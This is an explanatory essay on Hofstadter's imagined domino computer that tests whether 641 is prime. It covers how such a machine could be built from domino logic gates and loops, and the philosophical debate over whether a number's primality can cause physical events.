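# Hofstadter's domino computer and what it takes to understand how a machine computes

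## What did Hofstadter imagine, and what was he arguing?

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Douglas Hofstadter imagined a machine made of falling dominoes that works out whether a number is prime, meaning a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. He used it as a thought experiment about explanation. Suppose somebody asks why one domino stays upright while others fall. One answer is that the domino before it never fell. Another is that 641, the number the machine is working on, is prime. Hofstadter thought the second answer was much better, and he wanted readers to agree because he planned to make a similar point about brains.

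Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). By his own account, people liked that book for many reasons but missed its central message, a theory of what a self is. He tried again to explain it in *I Am a Strange Loop*. On this theory, what a person calls "I" is a very abstract pattern in the brain that represents itself. The theory requires that patterns be able to cause things. If molecules and nerve cells do all the causing, a self that consists of patterns seems to have no effect. Hofstadter therefore discusses simpler cases in his third chapter, "The Causal Potency of Patterns", before he comes to the self. The dominoes are the first of these cases, on pages 37 to 39.

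### The machine and the question

Hofstadter imagined a network of spring-loaded dominoes, which he called the "domino chainium". When a neighbour knocks one over, it lies flat for a short "refractory" period (the term in physiology for the pause a nerve cell needs before it can fire again) and then flips back up. An ordinary row of dominoes falls once and carries one signal, but a row of these can carry signal after signal, so a network of them might be able to compute. Rows can fork, so that one signal becomes two, or meet, so that several signals jointly trigger another. A row can also bend into a loop and keep a signal circulating. Hofstadter grants that timing would matter a great deal in such a network, but he sets the issue aside, remarking twice that "details do not concern us".

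To enter a number, one sets up that many dominoes, end to end, in a stretch of the network reserved for input. Hofstadter picks 641. Someone tips the machine's first domino, and soon all 641 input dominoes have fallen and set off various loops. One loop presumably tests whether 2 divides the number, another whether 3 does, and so on, though Hofstadter does not say how a loop of dominoes could do this. If a loop finds a divisor, a particular row called the divisor stretch falls, which shows that the number is not prime. If the machine tests all the potential divisors and finds none, a different row, the prime stretch, falls. For 641, the prime stretch falls and the divisor stretch never does.

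The machine does only this. In *Going loopy over consciousness*, his review of the book for Physics World, the physicist David Deutsch describes a computer "designed to factorize integers", but a factorizing machine given 15 would have to output 3 and 5. Hofstadter's machine topples its divisor stretch without showing which divisor it found. The error makes little difference for 641, whose only divisors are 1 and itself.

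Hofstadter could have used any prime, but he explains in an endnote that he chose 641, an "oddball integer," for its history. The seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat had conjectured that every number of the form $2^{2^n}+1$ is prime. Leonhard Euler disproved this by showing that 641 divides the case $n=5$, which is 4,294,967,297.

Hofstadter then imagines an observer who doesn't know what the machine is for. The observer watches closely for a while, points at a domino in the divisor stretch, and asks why it never falls.

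The local answer is "Because its predecessor never falls, you dummy!" Hofstadter concedes that this is correct as far as it goes, but calls it "myopic to the point of silliness". The observer can ask the same question about the predecessor, get the same reply, and continue up the row. Each answer only moves the puzzle to the next domino.

The primality answer is "Because 641 is prime." Hofstadter says it is just as correct, and in some sense "far more on the mark", but he points out that it is odd because it doesn't mention dominoes, gravity, springs or anything else in the room. It explains a physical event with arithmetic, a subject he says is as remote from dominoes as quarks are from the Cold War "domino theory" about communism spreading from country to country. Yet it seems to settle the matter, and it also explains why the dominoes in the prime stretch *did* fall, which the observer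 hadn't asked about.

Hofstadter concludes that the primality of 641 is "the best explanation, perhaps even the only explanation" of which dominoes fell and which did not. The "perhaps" matters because he has just granted that the local answer is correct, and a correct answer to a "why" question, even an unhelpful one, would normally count as some sort of explanation. He argues for "best", but "only" seems to be a flourish, or else he means that nothing else would satisfy a person who truly wanted to know. He then puns that 641 is "the prime mover" and asks who shoves whom around in there, a question that runs through the whole chapter.

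### Jams, gases and levels

Hofstadter's next example came to him in a traffic jam on a country freeway, where he imagined honking to make the car in front get out of the way. He realized this made a little sense, since he would gain one car's length if that car vanished. But blaming the car in front is another local explanation, because that car is stuck behind the one ahead of it. The cause of the jam may be a ball game that just ended three miles up the road, a blizzard ten miles on, or everyone heading for Silicon Valley at 7:30 on a weekday morning. Knowing how cars work would not help a driver understand any of this.

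He then puts the same driver in fog so thick that only one bumper is visible. Honking is now much less foolish, because for all the driver knows, that single car is the entire problem. So the silliness of a local answer depends partly on how much the person giving it can see.

The traffic jam differs from the dominoes in a way the chapter doesn't mention. A ball game happens at a particular place and time, and when it ends it puts cars on the road. The primality of 641 has no place or time, and 641 was prime before anyone set up a domino. The traffic jam is good support for looking beyond the neighbouring car or domino for an explanation, but weaker support for the idea that the explanation might lie in arithmetic.

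For that idea Hofstadter relies on levels of description, which are fine-grained or coarse vocabularies for talking about something. In principle one could write down an equation for every molecule in a gas, but he says the resulting text would not lead to anyone's understanding of anything. One could instead give only the gas's temperature, pressure and volume. People can use this short description because it leaves out nearly all the information. Physicists explain the coarse laws of heat by the statistics of the molecules underneath. Hofstadter accepts this completely, but argues that once the coarse laws hold reliably, one can ignore the molecules and think only in terms of those laws.

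Engineers design car engines without plotting the paths of $10^{23}$ molecules. They reason that the spark plug fires, the gas heats up, its pressure rises, and therefore the piston moves outwards. Hofstadter draws attention to the word "therefore", which makes a causal claim in an explanation that doesn't mention molecules. The molecules could take other paths, or be of another kind, and the piston would still move as long as they pushed on it together. He gives a similar example about hearing a Chopin étude when he was eight. If his mother had put the needle down a millisecond later, every air molecule in the room would have moved differently, but he would have heard the same music.

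Hofstadter argues that primality can play a causal role in a physical system, because the "most efficient and most insight-affording explanation" of the machine's behaviour depends on it. He compares treating 641's primality as a physical cause to treating a gas's temperature as a physical cause of its pressure. He adds that no extra force is at work. The laws of physics alone move every domino, and the "global arrangement" of the dominoes, which a person can either notice or miss, determines the outcome. Many readers will accept that the arrangement is a cause but still doubt that primality is, since an arrangement of dominoes is as physical as the dominoes are and temperature is a property of the gas, while primality is a property of a number.

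"High" and "low" are loose words, and the neuroscientist David Marr set out a stricter scheme for computing machines in his book *Vision* (1982). Marr held that to understand a device that processes information, one has to know three things about it. The first is its function, meaning which output goes with which input. (Marr called this the "computational theory" and included under it the reasons why that function suits the job.) In the domino computer, 641 goes with a falling prime stretch and 15 with a falling divisor stretch. The second is the algorithm, the procedure by which the device gets from input to output, which in this case is trying out possible divisors. The third is the implementation, the physical parts and events that carry out the procedure, which here are dominoes, springs and well-timed collisions.

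The three levels are fairly easy to separate. A clerk who looked the number up in a printed list of primes would compute the same function as the domino machine with a different algorithm. A clerk who tried the same divisors in the same order with a pencil would follow the machine's algorithm in a different implementation. Marr thought that students of the brain too often went straight to the implementation, and he compared studying perception through nerve cells alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Hofstadter similarly says that someone who looks only at the heart's billions of cells may never notice that it is a pump.

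In Marr's terms the local answer belongs to the implementation. The primality answer joins a fact of arithmetic to the machine's function.

### From dominoes to brains

Hofstadter took the question of who shoves whom from Roger Sperry, a brain scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on patients whose cerebral hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Just before the domino chapter, Hofstadter quotes at length from Sperry's 1965 essay "Mind, Brain, and Humanist Values". In it, Sperry described the skull as full of causal forces, with "forces within forces within forces", and asked which of them control the others. He answered that ideas are near the top of the chain of command. Sperry thought an idea had as real a "causal potency" as a molecule or a nerve impulse, and wrote that ideas cause other ideas, both in the same brain and in other people's. Hofstadter used "causal potency"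 in his chapter title and devised the domino machine, in effect, to show how ideas could have this power without any magic.

Hofstadter was also arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who had made fun of the notion that a computer could think by describing computers made of absurd materials. In one of Searle's examples, millions of old beer cans bang into one another in imitation of nerve cells, until a single can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle asked whether anyone supposes that this apparatus is literally thirsty. Hofstadter found the image unfair, mostly because of the single can. No serious modeller, he argued, would put thirst in one can or one neuron. If such a system had anything like thirst, it would be a pattern across vast numbers of cans. When he introduces the dominoes a few pages later, he remarks that Searle, "so fond of unusual substrates for computation",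 ought to enjoy them.

Hofstadter compares the domino to a neuron. He imagines that someone could monitor any chosen neuron in his brain while he listened to music, and asked why neuron number 45826493842 never seems to fire. The local answer, that the neurons feeding into it never fire jointly, is correct but, he thinks, useless. A much better answer would be "Because Doug Hofstadter doesn't care for the style of Fats Domino", the New Orleans pianist and singer. He warns against imagining that one special neuron is responsible for musical taste, which would repeat the mistake of the single beer can. The neuron is more like one of the many voters in a national election.

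Mentioning a prime number explains what the dominoes do because somebody laid out the network so that its behaviour would follow the facts about primes. This explanation is hard to extend to neurons, since nobody arranged them to follow their owner's opinion of Fats Domino. Hofstadter replaces the builder with evolution, and he tries to make this plausible with another imagined machine, the "careenium". It is a frictionless pool table on which countless tiny magnetic marbles rush about and sometimes clump into large, slow balls. The table's walls flex when something outside touches them, and the clumps shift in response, so that over time their positions come to record what has happened outside. In a close-up film of the table, the marbles seem to push the clumps around. In a film shot from farther away and sped up, the marbles blur into a grey background and the clumps seem to act on one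 another, following a logic that has to do with what they stand for. Hofstadter says readers may suppose that such tables evolved.

Hofstadter replies that which view is true depends on "what level you choose to focus on". He cites the dominoes as his precedent, since he thinks it is legitimate at one level to say that the primality of 641 shoves them about. Over a hundred pages later, he writes more strongly that primality is what "most truly topples" the dominoes in the prime stretch. He concludes there that, for most purposes, the truest way to think about a brain is that ideas and desires push its "microstuff" around.

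He held this position with some discomfort. Late in the book, two characters called Strange Loop #641 and Strange Loop #642 argue about the self. #641, who speaks for Hofstadter's theory, keeps describing the world of particles as real and the "I" as a myth. #642 loses patience and objects that #641 liked the prime number explanation and kept calling it the real reason the domino didn't fall. #641 concedes the point and admits that the strict scientific view is sometimes "hopelessly useless, even if it's correct".

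Hofstadter had brains in mind, but trained networks now put people in the position of his observer. A trained network is a computer program made of a great many simple units, each of which takes in numbers, weights them, adds them up and passes the result on. The weights start out arbitrary, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts them a little at a time over a huge number of examples until the outputs are mostly right. The network's makers can then read every weight, much as the observer can see every domino, and may still not know what algorithm the network follows. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained networks. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) applied Hofstadter's example of the domino that never falls to these models in *Beyond World Models*, a paper first posted in November 2025, eighteen years after his book came out. They argued that a system could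 track every domino, predict every fall, and still not understand the machine.

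## How could falling dominoes test whether a number is prime?

Falling dominoes can test whether one number divides another. If each domino takes the same time, one step, to knock over the next, a signal takes 641 steps to run down a row of 641 dominoes. A second signal, running around a loop of seven dominoes, completes a lap every seven steps. If the second signal finishes a lap just as the first reaches the end of its row, then 7 divides 641, and otherwise it doesn't.

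This design, the nine-loop machine, is a reconstruction. It uses only parts that Hofstadter allowed himself, but other designs would fit his description too.

### Signals and gates

Computers are made of logic gates, small devices that combine signals standing for 1 and 0. In a domino computer, a row that falls carries a 1, and a row that stays up carries a 0. O'Keefe designed gates that use this convention in *Implementation of Logical Operations on a Domino Substrate* (2009). Stevens, in *Computing with Planar Toppling Domino Arrangements*, thought O'Keefe was probably the first to publish on the idea in any detail, and asked how much could be built from only plain rows and forks.

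A fork is three rows of dominoes meeting in a Y. A signal coming up the stem topples both arms. If the signal comes in along one arm instead, it runs down the stem and leaves the other arm standing, because a domino only knocks over what is in its path. The fork is an OR gate when signals enter through the arms, since the stem falls if one or both arms fall.

A plain row of dominoes can also act as a gate. Two signals that meet head-on stop each other because each reaches dominoes that have already fallen. A signal sent in at the left therefore comes out at the right unless another signal is coming the other way. Stevens (2012) calls this an AND-NOT operation in *Using transition systems to describe and predict the behaviour of structured excitable media*, and the nine-loop machine uses it in two places.

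An AND gate, which gives an output only when both of its inputs arrive, is harder to build. A heavy domino that topples only when two neighbours hit it at once would work, but Stevens built the gate with ordinary dominoes and 17 forks. In his gate, whichever signal arrives first splits into two copies that meet and cancel. In doing so, it knocks down part of the route that one copy of the second signal would take. When the second signal arrives, its other copy has nothing to collide with and becomes the output.

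A NOT gate is difficult to make with dominoes because it has to turn a 0 into a 1. A 0 is a row that stays standing, and a standing row can't push anything over. A standing row is also ambiguous, since it may represent a 0 or a 1 that hasn't arrived yet, and Stevens points out that one would have to wait forever to be sure.

O'Keefe's solution was a timing pulse, an extra signal that always runs. In his NOR gate, which should output 1 only if both inputs are 0, this signal runs toward the output and either input can block it, as long as the input gets there first. Stevens avoided this dependence on timing by giving every 1 or 0 a pair of rows, one of which falls for 1 and the other for 0. A NOT gate then only has to swap the two rows, and the fall of either row shows that the answer has arrived. He took the method from the mathematician John von Neumann. It uses many dominoes. A single NAND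 gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, takes 30 forks, and getting one pair of rows across another on a flat floor takes 140.

Hofstadter's divisor stretch and prime stretch are a pair of this kind. While the divisor stretch is standing, someone who watches only that stretch can't tell whether the number has no divisor or the test hasn't finished. If the prime stretch falls, the test has finished and found no divisor.

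### Dominoes that fall only once

People have built working computers out of ordinary dominoes. The best known is an adder that the mathematician Matt Parker and a team of volunteers set up at the Manchester Science Festival in October 2012. *The Domino Computer* (2012), an account by one of the team, says it used about ten thousand dominoes and could add any two three-bit numbers (0 to 7). Each binary column had a small circuit to add the digits and pass on a carry. Each column had to wait for the previous one to finish, so the builders ran a separate "clock" row past all of them and made it very long and winding so that it would never overtake a carry.

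The team also built a bigger version for four-bit numbers, up to 15. According to Think Maths' *Domino Computer worksheets*, teaching materials from Parker's colleagues, the work took twelve people six hours. Gizmodo, in *10,000 Falling Dominoes That Actually Work As a Simple Computer*, noted that the run had a "small calculating glitch". One signal had leaked between neighbouring rows, and another had arrived at the wrong time.

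In 2018, school students in Oman added five-bit numbers with 15,000 dominoes. One of them told the Oman Observer, in *ABA Oman students set world record for dominoes circuit*, that their first three attempts had failed. Finnish high school students added six-bit numbers in January 2024. Timing, which Hofstadter could treat as a detail, has caused real builders a good deal of trouble, even though their machines only had to add two small numbers.

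None of these adders contains a working loop, and none could, because a signal sent round a loop of ordinary dominoes stops when it gets back to its starting point, where the dominoes have already fallen. The adders therefore can't store information by keeping a signal moving, reuse one part for many steps of a calculation, or take a second number without hours of rebuilding.

Single-use dominoes could still test for primes. Stevens showed that they can compute any function that takes a fixed number of binary digits as input, and testing whether a number is prime is such a function if one limits the number's size. One could also unroll each loop into a row with a fresh domino for every step. The builder has to decide in advance how long the calculation can run and set out enough dominoes for it.

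Hofstadter's springs remove that restriction, but he didn't discuss where their energy would come from. An ordinary domino falls using the energy a person gave it by standing it up. A self-resetting domino needs new energy every time, so something would have to keep winding the springs.

Some real materials recover in this way. Stevens classes dominoes among "excitable media", in which a disturbance travels without dying away. A forest fire, like a run of ordinary dominoes, can pass only once, because burnt trees don't burn again. But in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture in which waves of activity spread, each region recovers after a wave has passed and can carry another, as Hofstadter's imaginary dominoes can. Researchers have made logic gates from this reaction.

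### A loop for each divisor

The nine-loop machine has one input row, which holds $n$ dominoes for an input of $n$. Tipping the first domino sends a signal through forks with arms of equal length, so the input row and all nine loops start at the same moment.

In the loop with $d$ dominoes, the signal returns to its starting point at steps $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on, and each time it passes a fork there. One arm continues round the loop, and the other is an exit row that carries a copy of the signal to an AND gate. The input signal reaches the end of its row once, at step $n$, and then runs to the same gate along a row as long as the exit row. So the two signals meet at the gate only if $d$ divides $n$. The gate has to respond to signals that arrive together and ignore those a step apart. With the heavy domino, this means that a single knock mustn't leave it wobbling.

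The design needs two repairs, one of them to the small loops. In a loop of $d$ dominoes, each domino falls every $d$ steps, so it has to be upright again in less time than that. With 23 dominoes there may be time to spare, but with two, each would have to fall and recover before the other had finished falling on it. Either the dominoes must reset extremely fast, or the small loops need a different layout. For example, a loop of 64 dominoes with an exit at every second domino would also send out a signal every two steps. Each exit would need its own gate, because a single row shared by all the exits would itself have to recover every two steps.

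The other repair concerns the first lap. Suppose the input is 7. The signal in the 7-loop finishes its first lap at step 7, exactly when the input signal arrives, and the machine reports a divisor. It is right that 7 divides 7, but this is no reason to call 7 composite. The machine must therefore ignore each loop's first lap and count only from $2d$ onwards. A head-on collision will do this. When the machine starts, it also sends one signal backwards along each exit row, timed to meet the first lap's signal partway and cancel it. The row then recovers and lets all later signals through. (An input of 1 needs separate treatment, because no loop finds a divisor and yet 1 doesn't count as prime.)

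Derrick Henry Lehmer, later a well-known number theorist, built a very similar machine out of bicycle chains in 1926, when he was an undergraduate at Berkeley. *Derrick Henry Lehmer*, by his friend Huskey, describes 19 loops of chain, one for each prime up to 67, hanging from sprockets on one motor-driven shaft, while a counter recorded how many links had gone by. To explain the principle, Huskey supposes that each chain has a pin on its starting link. If a pin is at the top after $N$ links, that chain's prime divides $N$. If no pin is there, $N$ has no prime divisor up to 67. At 3,000 links a minute, the machine would have reached 641 in about 13 seconds.

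Lehmer had the same problem with small loops, because very short chains were impractical. He used longer chains with several pins, including a 64-link chain for the prime 2. The layout above comes from this design.

Lehmer wanted the machine for harder work than checking small primes. It searched for numbers that left particular remainders when divided by many different numbers, and in about two hours it found what he needed to split the 16-digit number 9,999,000,099,990,001 into two factors. In *Lehmer Sieves*, Williams describes a later version, for which Lehmer took surplus Navy delay lines, components that hold back an electrical signal for a fixed time, and fed their outputs to an AND circuit that could check a million numbers a second. This version was even closer to Hofstadter's idea because only the signals went round, as in a loop of dominoes, whereas the bicycle chains themselves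 had to turn.

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* describes a purely abstract counterpart to the dominoes called a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Patterns bounce back and forth with periods equal to successive odd numbers and mark off the multiples of those numbers. The gaps that remain are the primes.

### What happens with 641 and 637

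The machine needs only nine loops to test 641, rather than one for every number from 2 to 640. If a number is the product of two smaller ones, they can't both be larger than its square root, because their product would be too big. The square root of 641 is about 25.3, so if 641 had a divisor other than 1 and itself, it would have one no greater than 25. That divisor would either be prime or have a smaller prime divisor, which would also divide 641. The machine therefore only needs to try the primes up to 25, which are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. These nine loops give the right answer for every input from 2 to 840 but the wrong answer for 841, which is 29 × 29.

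The table shows where each loop's signal is when the input signal reaches the end of its row, if the dominoes reset fast enough for each loop to have its simple layout. It compares 641 with 637, an input only four dominoes shorter.

| Dominoes in loop | 641: full laps | 641: dominoes into next lap | 637: full laps | 637: dominoes into next lap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 320 | 1 | 318 | 1 |
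| 3 | 213 | 2 | 212 | 1 |
| 5 | 128 | 1 | 127 | 2 |
| 7 | 91 | 4 | 91 | 0 |
| 11 | 58 | 3 | 57 | 10 |
| 13 | 49 | 4 | 49 | 0 |
| 17 | 37 | 12 | 37 | 8 |
| 19 | 33 | 14 | 33 | 10 |
| 23 | 27 | 20 | 27 | 16 |

The number of dominoes a signal has travelled into its next lap is the remainder when the input is divided by the loop's length. For 641 none of the remainders is zero, so when the input signal arrives at the nine gates, no loop has a signal there to meet it. The loops of 2, 3 and 5 come closest, each missing by one step. No gate gives an output, so nothing pushes the divisor stretch.

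With 637, the signal in the 7-loop has just completed its 91st lap, so that loop's gate fires. The gate of the 13-loop also fires, because 637 is 13 × 49. A series of OR gates joins the outputs of all nine gates into one row, and the divisor stretch falls just as it would for a single divisor.

The prime stretch needs a NOT because it has to fall when no divisor has been found, and the end of the input row supplies the timing pulse. One branch of the input signal goes to the gates, and another takes a long detour towards the prime stretch, like the clock row in Manchester. If any gate fires, part of its signal enters the detour from the far end and blocks it. The prime stretch therefore stays up for 637, where a gate fires, and falls for 641, where none does.

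By step 641, the input row has toppled 641 dominoes. Each of the nine loops has also toppled one domino per step, bringing the total to 6,410. The loops contain just 100 dominoes between them, so each of those has fallen nearly 58 times on average. If the loops were unrolled into straight rows of single-use dominoes, the same run would need 6,410 dominoes, plus more for the connecting rows. The nine loops complete 956 laps in all, and every lap sends a signal along an exit row.

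A world model is an internal representation that tracks a machine's parts and how they change. Gupta and Pruthi describe a world model of the domino computer as a record of whether each domino is standing or fallen at each moment. For this run, the record would have to include at least 6,410 topplings, none in the divisor stretch, whereas Hofstadter explains in four words why that stretch never fell.

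## Does the primality of 641 cause anything?

The number of dominoes in the input row is a cause of what the divisor stretch does. If someone takes away four of the 641, the stretch falls. The primality of 641 is much less clearly a cause, because nobody can take it away and it has no place or time. Hofstadter thought it was a cause because the best explanation of what the stretch does depends on it. He was probably right that it belongs in the explanation, but a fact can help explain an event without causing it.

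### From best explanation to cause

Hofstadter granted that the laws of physics settle every fall without any extra force. But he reasoned that the primality of 641 "does play a causal role" because the explanation that gives the most insight depends on it. Even if he was right about the explanation, the conclusion doesn't follow, as a different domino puzzle shows. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, tries to cover the other 62 squares with 31 flat dominoes, each the size of two squares, and fails. The best explanation is that the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. This gives far more insight than a list of which domino got in the way of which. But the colours do nothing to the dominoes, and she would fail in the same way on a plain wooden board. The edges of the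 board and the other dominoes block her, not the inequality of 32 and 30.

How good an explanation is also depends on who wants it. A technician replacing a jammed domino needs the local answer, while a visitor who wonders what the machine is for needs the primality answer. But what caused the domino to stay up shouldn't depend on who is asking.

Perhaps by "causal role" Hofstadter meant only that a good explanation of the machine has to mention primality. His conclusion would then follow directly, but it would add nothing to what he had already said about explanation. This meaning would also be an odd basis for his later claim that primality "most truly topples" the dominoes.

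### Deutsch's support and his complaint

Deutsch wrote in *Physics World* that he saw "no escape from this argument," and he called it "arbitrary and fallacious" to treat explanations in terms of particles as more fundamental than others. In the fifth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he supplied a premise that Hofstadter had left out. He argued that if our best explanation in some field refers to a thing, we have to accept that the thing exists. By this rule, physicists should stop believing in a force of gravity, since general relativity explains falling without one. By the same rule, we should believe in numbers, because the best explanation of the standing domino refers to a prime number.

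Deutsch also followed the local answer to its end. The observer could ask about one predecessor after another, billions of times because of the loops, and eventually reach the domino that someone tipped to start the machine. The observer would then have established that none of the motion that began there reaches the domino in question. Deutsch pointed out that we already knew this. The observer wanted to know why the domino doesn't fall, not whether it does. Deutsch corrected Hofstadter on one point, saying that the explanation also needs the physics, to show why prime numbers matter to this arrangement of dominoes at all.

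Deutsch's premise supports only the claim that numbers exist. Someone could accept that and still doubt that numbers cause anything, because they think only physical things push other things. Deutsch replied that laws of physics don't push anything either, since they only explain and predict. He also argued that if the laws and the initial state of the universe leave nothing for a mind or a computer program to do, they leave nothing for one atom to do to another. He added that the laws of motion don't mention causes, and that one can use them to calculate the past from the future as well as the reverse.

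These are good replies to someone who wants to reserve the word "cause" for particles, but they don't show that primality is a cause. Deutsch's own example of a large-scale cause is a chess program that beats you. If nobody had installed the program, you wouldn't have lost to it, whereas 641 couldn't have failed to be prime.

Deutsch complained, in the review and again in his book, that Hofstadter later abandoned the argument. He quoted Hofstadter as holding that consciousness cannot "push material stuff around" because "physical law alone would suffice" to determine how that stuff behaves. If this reasoning rules out the self as a cause, it should also rule out primality.

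Those phrases do appear in *I Am a Strange Loop*, but in a list of mocking questions Hofstadter asks dualists, who believe that consciousness is a non-physical ingredient added to the brain. He capitalizes their "Consciousness" to distinguish it from his own version, and asks how a "dollop" of it could move matter that already obeys physical law. He had ruled out this extra force when he introduced the dominoes. One chapter after these questions, near the end of the book, he still uses the domino example to support the power of desires. Writing about free will, he says that our wants really do cause us to act, "at least to the extent that 641's primeness can cause a domino" to fall.

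Deutsch was right that Hofstadter wavered. In the chapter on the self, Hofstadter writes that "causality gets turned around" when people perceive themselves, so that the "I" only seems to be in charge. Later, his mouthpiece Strange Loop #641 says that people's categories are very coarse compared with the level where "the true causality of the universe resides". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a number's primality really makes dominoes fall. Hofstadter evidently noticed the problem, since Strange Loop #642 makes much the same objection as Deutsch, but Hofstadter never repaired the argument.

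### If the physics is enough

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument against higher-level causes, the exclusion argument, in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and other works. His argument was about mental causes. Suppose a woman reaches for a glass because she wants a drink. Events in her nerves and muscles are enough to move her arm. If her desire is not one of those physical events, it seems to have nothing left to do. It could be a second, independent cause, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. But it is hard to believe that such a coincidence happens every time anyone acts on a desire. Kim concluded that the desire must either be identical to a physical cause or have no effect.

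The same reasoning applies to the prime stretch. A signal comes down the detour and knocks it over, and the signal is enough. If the primality of 641 is something further, it has no work to do. (The standing domino is a more awkward case, because no push ever reaches it. The local answer explains an absence by another absence, and some philosophers doubt that absences can be causes or effects at all.)

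Critics objected that the exclusion argument would rule out nearly every cause people talk about, including hearts and hurricanes. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has. A ten-kilogram table can have effects that no single molecule in it can, even though its weight comes from its parts. By the same reasoning, he could allow that a row of 641 dominoes has effects that a single domino doesn't.

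"The primality of 641" can refer to two different facts. One is that the input row contains a prime number of dominoes, which became true when somebody set up the row and will stop being true if somebody adds a domino. The other is that the number 641 is prime, which would be true even if nobody had ever made a domino. Kim's argument doesn't count against the first fact being a cause, because that fact is only about how many dominoes there are. It does count against the second, as does the simpler objection that causes happen at some place and time. Philosophers of mathematics take this separation between numbers and events seriously. Paul Benacerraf asked in *Mathematical Truth* (1973) how people could know anything about numbers if numbers never affect them.

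Explanations exclude one another much less than causes do. In *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) give the example of a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations, because it is very unlikely that both started the fire. Lightning and climate change are not rivals, because lightning explains the fire at the level of weather and climate change explains it at the level of climate. A person who knows about both understands the fire better. The local answer and the primality answer can both be correct in the same way. But 641's primality can't change as the climate can, so the example doesn't make primality a cause.

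The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a milder position than Kim in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He says that he scratched his nose because it itched and that the nose was made of particles obeying physical laws the whole time, and he sees no conflict between these claims. In his view, large-scale causes are real but pose no problem for physics.

Aaronson was replying to Erik Hoel, who had argued that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than a complete one. Aaronson illustrated Hoel's argument with a system that has eight possible states. It moves to state 1 from any of states 1 to 7, and it stays in state 8 if it starts there. If all eight starting states are equally likely, learning the starting state gives about 0.54 bits of information about the next state. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are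 equally likely.) The coarse description groups states 1 to 7 as A and calls state 8 B. If A and B are equally likely, learning which one the system started in gives a full bit, so the coarse description seems more informative.

Aaronson saw that the two calculations used different odds. State 8 had a one in eight chance in the first and a one in two chance in the second. If both use the same odds, the exact state always tells you at least as much as the group, because you can work out the group from the state. Hoel wrote a five-page response, but Aaronson stood by his criticism. The exact state of the dominoes also tells you at least as much as the primality of the number. Someone who knows the position of every domino can count the input row and work out that the number is prime, but knowing only that it is prime doesn't tell you where any particular domino is. Primality therefore adds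 no predictive power to a full physical description, although it can save an enormous amount of work.

### A smaller role for primality

Several philosophers have looked for a position between "primality topples dominoes" and "primality does nothing". Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit set one out in *Program Explanation* (1990). Suppose a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules broke the glass by hitting it, but the temperature made it more or less certain that some molecules would hit it hard enough. If these hadn't, others would have. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs" for the cracking. They took the word from computing, where a program ensures that certain things will happen and the hardware produces them.

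This fits the domino computer. If the builder moved the loops around, or made all the dominoes a little slower, the individual topplings would be different. But as long as the machine still worked and the input row still held a prime number of dominoes, no gate would fire and the divisor stretch would stay up. The primality of the number is relevant to the outcome even though it doesn't push anything. Aidan Lyon argued in 2012 that mathematical facts themselves could play this programming role. But the temperature in the flask could have been lower, and then the glass would have survived, whereas 641 is prime whatever anyone does. That fact alone also doesn't guarantee anything about dominoes, because a builder still has to connect the loops properly and someone has to put 641 dominoes in the row.

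In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo asked how detailed a cause should be. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being red is a better choice of cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Being red includes what the peck required and leaves out the rest. Yablo called this proportionality.

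As an account of why the domino stayed standing, the complete record of 6,410 topplings is far too detailed. Even "the row held 641 dominoes" is too specific, like "scarlet", because the domino would also have stood for 643. The nine-loop machine is reliable for inputs from 2 to 840. In that range, the domino stands for all 146 primes and falls for all 693 composites, so "the row held a prime number of dominoes" separates the two groups exactly. Proportionality therefore gives Hofstadter much of what he wanted, including an explanation of why the primality answer seems better than a fuller one.

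Primality stops matching the nine-loop machine's behaviour at 841, the first composite number the machine misses. If the machine accepts rows of any length, the feature that fits its behaviour is having no prime factor up to 23 other than the number itself. Yablo's test only helps one choose between candidates that could be causes. It favours a fact about how many dominoes are in a row, but it doesn't make a truth of arithmetic an event.

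James Woodward's account of causes in *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the easiest to apply to a machine. Roughly, one thing causes another if someone could change the second by changing the first, without interfering with the second in some other way. Removing one domino from the input row leaves 640, which is even, so the divisor stretch falls. Removing four also makes it fall, while adding two leaves it standing. By Woodward's test, the number of dominoes in the row is a cause. So is whether that number is prime, at least up to 840, because changing it to any composite number in that range makes the stretch fall.

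### What if 641 were not prime?

None of these experiments changes the primality of 641. Removing four dominoes only changes the input to 637. To test the primality itself in the same way, someone would have to keep all 641 dominoes in the row and make 641 composite, which is impossible in principle. Woodward allows interventions that nobody could carry out in practice, but he requires that they at least make sense.

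On David Lewis's account of "what if" sentences, we can't settle the matter by thinking about whether the domino would have fallen if 641 had been composite. Under the standard theory, due to Robert Stalnaker and Lewis, we judge such a sentence by looking at the possible situations most like our own in which the "if" part is true. There are no possible situations in which 641 is composite, and on Lewis's version this makes every sentence that starts "If 641 had been composite" true, because nothing can make it false. "If 641 had been composite, the domino would have fallen" is true, but so is "If 641 had been composite, the domino would have stayed standing."

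People do seem to reason sensibly about false mathematics, however. Fermat thought that 4,294,967,297 was prime. Gauss later showed that whenever a number of Fermat's form is prime, one can draw a regular polygon with that many sides using only a ruler and compass. So it sounds right to say that if Fermat had been correct, one could have drawn a regular polygon with 4,294,967,297 sides with these tools, and wrong to say that one could not have, even though both statements start from the same impossibility.

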